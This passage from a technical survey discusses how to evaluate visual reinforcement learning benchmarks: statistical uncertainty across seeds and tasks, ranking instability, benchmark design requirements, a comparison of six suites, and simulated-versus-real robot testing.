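where M is the number of tasks and X_m and Y_m are scores on task m. When Agarwal and colleagues applied it to published claims of progress on Procgen, several of the supposed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. One algorithm, UCB-DrAC, had a 40% to 50% chance of beating the method it claimed to improve on. On six DeepMind Control tasks without visual changes, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had claimed to beat.

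Large tables can also make chance differences look like real ones. Comparing VIGOR with eight baselines on ten tasks gives 80 comparisons. If no method were better than another and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about four would look convincing by luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the usual confidence levels are misleading unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by that number, which leaves about 0.06% for each comparison. VIGOR has the highest mean on all ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to luck than any single win.

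### More seeds or more tasks

The stratified bootstrap keeps the list of tasks fixed, so it estimates how the result would vary if someone trained the same algorithms again on the same tasks. It does not estimate whether A would also beat B on other tasks, even with more seeds.

A simple model separates the two sources of uncertainty. Let the score of algorithm i on task t with seed s be

Y_its = μ_i + d_t + u_it + e_its

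Here μ_i is algorithm i's average score over all the tasks that could have been in the benchmark, and d_t is how easy task t is for all algorithms. The term u_it, with variance σ²_task, is how much task t helps or hurts algorithm i in particular. The term e_its, with variance σ²_seed, is the effect of the random seed. We assume that the u and e terms are independent and have mean zero.

Now average over T tasks with S seeds each, and subtract algorithm B's average from A's. The easiness terms d_t cancel, because both algorithms face the same tasks. This leaves

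D = (μ_A − μ_B) + (ū_A − ū_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

where a bar marks an average. Each ū is an average of T independent terms, so its variance is σ²_task/T. Each ē is an average of TS terms, so its variance is σ²_seed/(TS). Both algorithms contribute the same amount, which gives

Var(D) = 2 (σ²_task/T + σ²_seed/(TS))

Extra seeds reduce only the second term. The table uses illustrative numbers, with both standard deviations set to 10 points. The last column assumes that A is truly 10 points better and that the errors follow a normal distribution.

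| Tasks | Seeds per task | Runs per algorithm | Standard error of the difference | Chance that B comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 14.8 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 6.3 | 6% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 14.1 | 24% |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 7.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 5.0 | 2% |

For a total of ten runs, ten tasks with one seed each give less than half the standard error of one task with ten seeds. Increasing the number of seeds on the single task from ten to 1,000 barely reduces the error. A stratified bootstrap on the single task would miss most of this error because it measures only the variation between seeds. With ten seeds, it would give a standard error of about 4.5 instead of 14.8.

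The driving results in RL-ViGen are a real example with T = 1. SRM's lead in low light comes from five seeds on one highway task. The spread between those seeds gives no information about whether SRM would lead on another driving task.

With several tasks, one can estimate the total error directly from the difference between two algorithms on each task. In DeepMind Control, VIGOR's leads over SRM on the six tasks are 81, 8, 18, 6, 41 and 0.3 points. Their average is 25.6 and their standard deviation is 31, so the standard error is 31/√6, or about 12.5. Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of tasks, gives a 95% interval from about −7 to 58, which includes zero. The bootstrap intervals for the two methods' means, 773.6 to 781.5 and 747.2 to 756.7, are nevertheless about 17 points apart.

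These results are consistent because VIGOR may well be better on these six tasks while its advantage on a seventh remains uncertain. All six differences favour VIGOR, which is some evidence of a general advantage, but more than half of the total difference comes from the walking task. Six uneven values are also too few for a precise interval.

The model treats the tasks as a random sample from some larger collection, which benchmark tasks are not. Researchers choose them because they are available and cheap to run, and because existing algorithms can learn them. Tasks from one simulator also tend to favour the same algorithms. If the u terms for any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the task part of the formula becomes

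σ²_task (1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T

With ρ = 0.5, the standard error for ten tasks with one seed each rises from 6.3 to 11.4. Adding more such tasks never brings the task part of the variance below ρσ²_task. Ten more walking and running tasks would therefore reduce the uncertainty about performance on robot arms by less than the simple formula suggests, and only tasks from other families could remove the rest.

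### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

Dehghani and colleagues measured how often a different choice of tasks would have produced a different winner. They ranked about 55 models by their scores on every possible subset of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and the order of the top three was different in almost 60 of the 70.

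They found the same with VTAB, which tests image-recognition models on 19 tasks in three categories: everyday photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tasks about the structure of a scene. Each category had a different winner among the 32 models. Similarly, in RL-ViGen the leading algorithm changes from one family to another.

Their closest evidence to visual reinforcement learning comes from RL Unplugged, a benchmark in which agents learn from recorded experience without acting in the environment. Dehghani and colleagues chose it because its results vary less between seeds, which makes the effect of the tasks easier to see. They compared the ranking of seven algorithms on each task with their ranking over all tasks, using Kendall's rank correlation:

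τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

The rank correlation between a single task and the full set averaged about 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine DeepMind Control tasks. Seven algorithms form 21 pairs, so a correlation of 0.54 means that a single task orders about 16 pairs the same way as the full set and about five the opposite way. A task's agreement with the other tasks is probably lower, because the task itself counts towards the full set's ranking.

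*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from agents built on language models. It tested whether a small selection of tasks can stand in for a whole benchmark. Random selections did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case, on the SciCode benchmark, the rank correlation was −0.19. These agents and tasks are very different from those in visual reinforcement learning, so the figure shows only how badly an unlucky selection can turn out.

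Dehghani and colleagues add that researchers in reinforcement learning are unusually free to choose their own tasks and scoring rules. In language processing, by contrast, reviewers expect results on certain standard benchmarks. An author who can choose the tasks may, even unintentionally, settle on those that suit a new method. The variance formula does not account for this, because it assumes that nobody looked at the scores before choosing the tasks.

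## What a benchmark needs before its conclusions can be trusted

A standard benchmark stops researchers from picking tasks that suit their own method. It can still mislead, because its designers chose the tasks, visual changes and scoring rule. How much a benchmark must include depends on the claim. A company checking whether its warehouse robot will cope with new lamps needs to test only one task, under one kind of change, in the actual warehouse. A researcher who claims that one algorithm handles visual change better than another needs to test many more tasks and kinds of change.

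The table lists eight requirements for broad claims of this second kind. For each one, the middle column gives a wrong conclusion a reader might draw if the requirement were missing. Most of these examples are based on cases from RL-ViGen.

| Requirement | Conclusion that may be false without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several task families, with several tasks in each | SRM is the best algorithm for poor light (tested on one highway task) | New training runs for every task |
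| Several kinds of change, each tested in every family | SGQN resists camera movement (tested only with a robot hand) | Programming each change in each simulator |
| Single-factor tests | A new arm colour confuses the agent (in a test that also moved the light) | Many more test conditions |
| Fixed dynamics and rewards, if the claim is about vision | The encoder cannot interpret a roundabout (though the agent may never have learned to steer around one) | New roads and robot bodies need a separate category |
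| Graded difficulty | Two algorithms are equally robust (because both score close to zero) | Several strengths of each change |
| Test conditions withheld from tuning | An algorithm generalises (though its developer chose settings that suit ten known scenes) | A second set of conditions for development |
| A common codebase | One way of altering images beats another (though the underlying algorithms also differ) | Reprogramming and retuning every method |
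| Evidence from real use | The winner in simulation will also be best on a real robot | Robots, staff and time |

Fixed dynamics is the requirement most likely to exclude useful tests, since people want to move policies to new roads and new robots. A benchmark can keep these tests if researchers also train an agent that reads the state directly, to measure how much of the failure is visual. In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) recorded simulated bodies in motion, storing the image and the underlying state at every step. They trained some policies on the images and others on the states. The scores of the policies trained on states are a rough upper limit for the others. Without distractors, the policies trained on images came close to this limit, but with moving distractors they fell far short.

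A benchmark needs tasks of graded difficulty because a test can be too hard to be informative. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that researchers with a new method can run only the eight hard pairs on which they tested other remedies. With ten seeds per pair and 1.5 hours per run, this would take 120 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) instead of about 500. Plain PPO almost always failed on seven of those pairs, though, so the smaller test could show improvements but hardly any harm. Replacing some of them with moderate pairs, such as the one with coarser pixels, would take the same computing time and let the test show both.

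It is hard to predict which changes are moderate. Kirk and colleagues propose an ordering based on what the agent saw in training. If it trained with a light at angles from 0° to 30° and from 60° to 90°, a test at 45° lies between familiar values and should be relatively easy, while one at 120° lies outside them and should be harder. They expect the hardest tests to involve new values of a property that has no natural order, such as which picture is in the background. Results from KAGE-Bench contradict this last expectation. Changing the background picture reduced the agents' success by 10%, while turning up the brightness, which does have a natural order, reduced it by 96%. Two photographs may share many colours and edges even though they have no natural order, and that similarity probably affects the network more. Designers therefore need to measure difficulty with trial runs, preferably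 with more than one algorithm.

A common codebase also has a drawback, because rewriting a method to fit it can change the method. Cherepanov and colleagues connected the official versions of CURL, DrQ and SVEA to their game, which kept each method as published but left several differences between these methods and plain PPO. Yuan and colleagues rewrote everything in one framework, which removed many of these differences but required changing some methods, including CURL. A careful researcher would first check that each rewritten method reproduces its published score on at least one original task.

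### Breadth against attribution

RL-ViGen covers many tasks but often changes several things at once, while KAGE-Bench usually makes the cause of a failure identifiable but has only one game. Their experiments are about the same size, so size does not explain the difference. RL-ViGen's comparison tests seven algorithms on seven tasks and six algorithms on the three hand tasks, with five seeds each, for a total of 335 training runs. KAGE-Bench's main experiment has 34 pairs with ten seeds each, or 340 runs. RL-ViGen's runs are spread over many tasks and algorithms, while KAGE-Bench's all use one algorithm in one game.

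Each choice suits a different claim. Yuan and colleagues wanted to know whether an algorithm's success carries over to other tasks, which single-factor tests in a platform game could not show, however many were run. Cherepanov and colleagues wanted to know which visual changes make a policy fail. They chose a simple game partly to reduce interference from exploration and learning difficulties, and they describe KAGE-Bench as a diagnostic tool rather than a stand-in for real applications.

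Some results can only be explained by a benchmark that isolates one visual change and covers several task families. Explaining SRM's lead in low light on the highway, for example, would require tests that change only the brightness, both in driving and in other task families. Neither benchmark provides all of these tests, because RL-ViGen's driving levels differ in several aspects of weather and light at once, and KAGE-Bench has no cars or robot arms.

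This conflict is less severe than it looks, because although every new task requires new agents, a new visual change usually requires only more test episodes. An agent trained on plain images can be tested any number of times. Cherepanov and colleagues trained new agents for every pair, even when two pairs had the same training images. Judging by the published descriptions, the 34 pairs have only 14 different training conditions, so 140 training runs could have covered all the pairs.

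When tests share agents, one unlucky set of agents would distort every result that depends on it. But sharing agents makes comparisons between changes more precise. If the same ten agents face a pink circle, a teal line and a pink line, any difference in how well they learned the game affects all three tests alike.

### Single-factor tests in several families

A benchmark could use the runs it saves this way to cover more tasks. Suppose it has five task families with four tasks in each. For every task and algorithm, researchers train five agents on plain images and five on varied images, since KAGE-Bench found that the variety of training backgrounds can make a large difference. They then test every agent on eight changes, one at a time:

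- the colour of the agent's body, or of the most important object if no body is visible
- the colour of the background
- a video background
- the brightness of the light
- a tilted camera
- a camera that has moved to the side
- moving objects that resemble the agent
- random noise over the whole picture

With three strengths of each change, there are 24 test conditions besides the training condition. The number of training runs per algorithm is

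families × tasks × training conditions × seeds = 5 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 200

The table compares this design with others. The 1.5 hours per run comes from KAGE-Bench and includes saving videos and copies of the network. The 10 hours is an assumed figure for slower simulators.

| Design | Runs per algorithm | GPU-hours per algorithm, at 1.5 hours per run | GPU-hours for eight algorithms, at 1.5 hours per run | GPU-hours for eight algorithms, at 10 hours per run |
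|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAGE-Bench as published | 340 | 510 | 4,080 | 27,200 |
| KAGE-Bench with shared agents | 140 | 210 | 1,680 | 11,200 |
| 34 pairs with separate agents, on one task in each of five families | 1,700 | 2,550 | 20,400 | 136,000 |
| Proposed design: 20 tasks, shared agents | 200 | 300 | 2,400 | 16,000 |

The proposed design needs fewer runs per algorithm than KAGE-Bench, although it has 20 tasks instead of one. Applying KAGE-Bench's method to five families would take more than eight times as many runs as the proposed design and still cover only one task per family.

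The hours per run are much less certain than the number of runs. KAGE-Bench's 1.5 hours is puzzling, since 25 million steps at the reported training speed of 52,000 per second would take about eight minutes. Regular testing may account for much of the rest. The game also runs entirely on the graphics processor, whereas many physics simulators depend on a slower central processor. Run time also depends on the algorithm. When Yuan and colleagues timed their algorithms on a walking task, DrQ-v2 was the fastest. SGQN needs extra time to compute a saliency map at every training step, and PIE-G has to pass each image through a large pre-trained network. At 10 hours per run, eight algorithms would take four graphics processors about five and a half months. That is too much for most individual papers but feasible for a shared project whose results others can reuse.

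Testing also takes compute. An agent that runs 20 episodes in each of the 25 conditions completes 500 episodes, or half a million steps if each episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in DeepMind Control. Yuan and colleagues trained their driving, navigation and manipulation agents for between 600,000 and 2 million frames, so testing on this scale would add noticeably to the total compute.

Cherepanov and colleagues suggest adding controllable colours, lights and backgrounds to a newer robot simulator that can simulate physics on graphics processors, such as MuJoCo Playground. Researchers could then run faster single-factor tests on robot tasks. Driving and indoor navigation would still need their own simulators.

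Single-factor tests also miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, tested five existing robot-arm models under 14 kinds of change. Success rates fell by 30% to 50% across the individual kinds of change, but by more than 75% when several changes occurred together. To measure whether two changes make each other worse, let s₀ be the score without either change, s_a and s_b the scores with one change each, and s_ab the score with both. The interaction is

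I = s_ab − s_a − s_b + s₀

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes with no change, 80% with a new colour, 70% with a tilted camera and 20% with both. If the two losses added up, it would succeed in 60% of episodes with both changes. The interaction is therefore −40 percentage points, which testing each change alone could not reveal. Eight changes form 28 pairs, so testing every pair at one strength would add 28 test conditions but no training runs.

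Even this design could not settle every question about rankings. Under the earlier model of uncertainty, with standard deviations of 10 points for both tasks and seeds, the standard error of the difference between two algorithms trained on plain images would be about 7.7 points within a family of four tasks. Over all 20 tasks, it would be 3.5 points if the tasks were independent. Testing whether one algorithm's lead differs between two families means subtracting one uncertain difference from another, which raises the standard error to about 11 points. The lead would have to differ by more than 21 points to stand out clearly. The claim that no algorithm is best everywhere is about leads that reverse between families, so it needs more tasks per family than a claim about which algorithm is best on average.

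### Levels generated from a random seed

Procgen creates variety differently, by using a program to generate its levels. Kirk and colleagues call this procedural content generation and argue that a benchmark should not rely on it alone. Their objection is to black-box generators, where the researcher chooses a seed but not what it will change.

With such a generator, the only real choice in test design is how many levels to train on. Researchers can train on one level, a small set or nearly all of them, then test on the rest or on the full range. They cannot test how an agent responds to a new background with the layout unchanged unless they label the generated levels or take the generator apart. Nor can they easily tell whether a test level contains a new combination of familiar elements or something entirely new. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks measure generalisation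 in a broad sense but make it hard to work on any specific weakness.

There are also good reasons to generate levels. Kirk and colleagues found that 21 of the 55 environments they surveyed (38%) use procedural generation, and they accept that it is often the only practical way to create a wide range of situations. Designing thousands of different mazes by hand, for example, would take too long. Kirk and colleagues also recommend making tests on levels the agent has not trained on the standard protocol throughout reinforcement learning, because such tests at least reveal which agents have memorised their training levels.

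Generating scenes also helps keep test conditions withheld. Dehghani and colleagues' review implies that a test with ten fixed scenes offers little protection once many researchers have tuned their methods to it. A generator can produce new scenes after a method is finished, so the method's developer cannot have tuned it to them. The developer can still tune to the generator's style, and the protection is lost if the test conditions are no longer of a new kind.

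Kirk and colleagues recommend combining program-generated content with settings that researchers control. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional climbing game, a program generates each floor's layout, and researchers can choose the floor's visual features. MiniHack, a set of dungeon games, lets researchers specify part of a level and have a program fill in the rest.

This combination could resolve the ambiguity in Procgen, where a new level may have both new artwork and a new layout. Researchers would train agents on one set of layouts in one visual style, then test them on all four combinations of old and new layouts and styles. Changing only the style would measure the effect of appearance, and changing only the layouts would measure the effect of layout. Changing both would show whether performance falls further than the separate losses would suggest. The argument against procedural generation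 is therefore about lack of access to the generator's settings, and a black-box benchmark could meet much of it by publishing them.

### How six suites compare

DMC-VB differs from the other suites because agents learn from recordings instead of acting in the environment. It has three locomotion tasks (a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid) and seven mazes in which a four-legged "ant" must reach a green ball. Ortiz and colleagues focus on behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions:

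L_BC = E ‖π(φ(o_t)) − a_t‖²

Here φ is the encoder, o_t the recorded image and a_t the recorded action. This loss includes no reward, so training with it is not reinforcement learning in the sense used here, although the paper also tests a method that uses recorded rewards.

In DMC-VB's locomotion tasks, the background, the camera and the body's colour vary together. The agents train on recordings with these distractors and then face new distractors from the same distribution, so the benchmark tests generalisation to new samples rather than to new kinds of images. Ortiz and colleagues test each policy 20 times during training and report its best score. This favours erratic methods, as reporting the maximum does in KAGE-Bench.

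Their main result also shows that a comparison can depend on dataset size, not just on tasks or images. Pretraining the encoder gave no advantage over plain behaviour cloning when there were a million steps of expert recordings, but pretraining it on recordings of mixed quality helped when there were only 20 expert episodes, especially with distractors. A benchmark with one dataset size would have supported only one of these conclusions.

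The table compares the suites on the requirements that concern their test conditions.

| Requirement | Procgen | Distracting Control Suite | DMC-GB2 | DMC-VB | RL-ViGen | KAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several task families | No, 16 video games | No, 6 tasks | No, 6 tasks | Partly: locomotion and mazes in one simulator | Yes, five | No, one game |
| Several kinds of change for each task | Artwork and layout | Colour, background, camera | Colour, video, rotation, shift | Three in locomotion; textures and colours in mazes | In the published tests, 13 of 21 possible combinations | Six categories |
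| Single-factor tests | No | One kind at a time | Partly; colour tests recolour everything | No | Few | Yes, with one exception |
| Fixed control problem | No, layouts vary | Yes | Yes | Yes, within each task | Not for new roads and robot bodies | Yes |
| Graded difficulty | Easy and hard games | Continuous scale | Two levels | None, static and dynamic | Two or three levels, some with added factors | Mostly one strength per change |
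| New conditions for a final test | Unlimited levels | Random colours and cameras; 30 reserved clips | 12 published test sets | New distractors, also used to pick the best score | Few scenes per level | Many unused settings |

None of the six suites meets all the requirements. The Distracting Control Suite comes closest on the visual side because it applies changes separately and on a continuous scale while keeping the physics fixed, but all its tasks come from one simulator. Kirk and colleagues considered it the most complete DeepMind Control variant when they wrote their survey, before DMC-GB2 and DMC-VB existed. The suite's β scale would be useful in KAGE-Bench, where a single strong setting often reduces success to nearly zero and so does not show how much change an agent can tolerate.

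RL-ViGen is the only benchmark with several clearly different task families. Its software can already change many properties separately, so researchers could improve its tests without building a new benchmark. For the robot arms, for example, they could test the same trained agents on the moving light, the arm colour and the video background one at a time, and then together.

### From simulated tests to real robots

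Yuan and colleagues hope that success in RL-ViGen will indicate that an algorithm suits real applications, but they have not tested their agents outside simulation and list this as a limitation. Some evidence on whether simulated tests predict real results comes from robot-arm policies that learn mainly from demonstrations, so it is more informative about the tests than about reinforcement learning algorithms.

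The Colosseum comes closest to the question of visual change. Pumacay and colleagues trained models on 20 simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations of each without any changes, then tested them for 25 episodes under each of 14 changes. Twelve alter the colour, texture or size of objects, the surroundings, the lighting or the camera, and the other two alter the dynamics through friction and mass. They also built physical versions of four tasks with 3D-printed objects, trained models on data from a real Franka Panda arm and applied similar changes.

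Results in simulation and reality were correlated, with an R² of 0.614. If this comes from an ordinary straight-line fit, the simulated results account for about 61% of the variation in the real ones. Simulation is therefore a useful guide to which changes harm performance, although a sizeable share of the variation remains unexplained and only four tasks were compared. The correlation does not show that simulation ranks algorithms correctly.

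In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied rankings directly by testing policies trained on real robot data in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they adjusted its stiffness and damping until replaying recorded actions produced nearly the same path. To make the images similar, they used real photographs as backgrounds and copied real textures onto objects. They report a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over about 1,500 episodes.

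They also introduced a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let R_i be the real success rate of policy i and R_{S,i} its simulated one. For two policies i and j,

V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

The measure is the average, across the N policies, of the worst ranking error involving each policy. A score of 0 means the simulator made no ranking errors. The following example uses invented success rates.

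| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which differ by only 5 points in reality, so its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.03. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which differ by 45 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.30. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 for both, although the second error would matter far more to someone choosing a policy. A low MMRV can also be misleading, because if all the policies have real success rates within 5 points of each other, MMRV cannot exceed 0.05, however poor the simulator is.

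A simulator that ranks one set of policies well may rank another badly. *AutoEval* (2025), a study of automated testing on real robots, found that SIMPLER matched real results well in some cases but was unreliable overall. Open-π₀, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions), did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a sink in simulation but succeeded often on the real robot. If a fourth policy in the example above succeeded 90% of the time in reality but 5% of the time in Simulator 1, the MMRV would rise from 0.03 to 0.36. The remaining differences between simulated and real images can evidently affect some policies much more than others. Visual reinforcement learning has the same problem when the renderer changes.

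*AutoEval* avoids this by running tests on real robots with little supervision. Its rankings rarely differed from those of human-run tests, and it reduced evaluators' time by more than 99%. This could make a real-world check of RL-ViGen more practical. Testing seven algorithms with five seeds each, under normal conditions and three visual changes, with 20 attempts per condition, would take 2,800 attempts on one task, or about 93 hours on one robot at two minutes per attempt. Even the normal condition would be out of distribution for agents trained only in simulation, because real camera images would be new to them. Researchers would therefore have to report results for that condition separately from the losses caused by the three visual changes.
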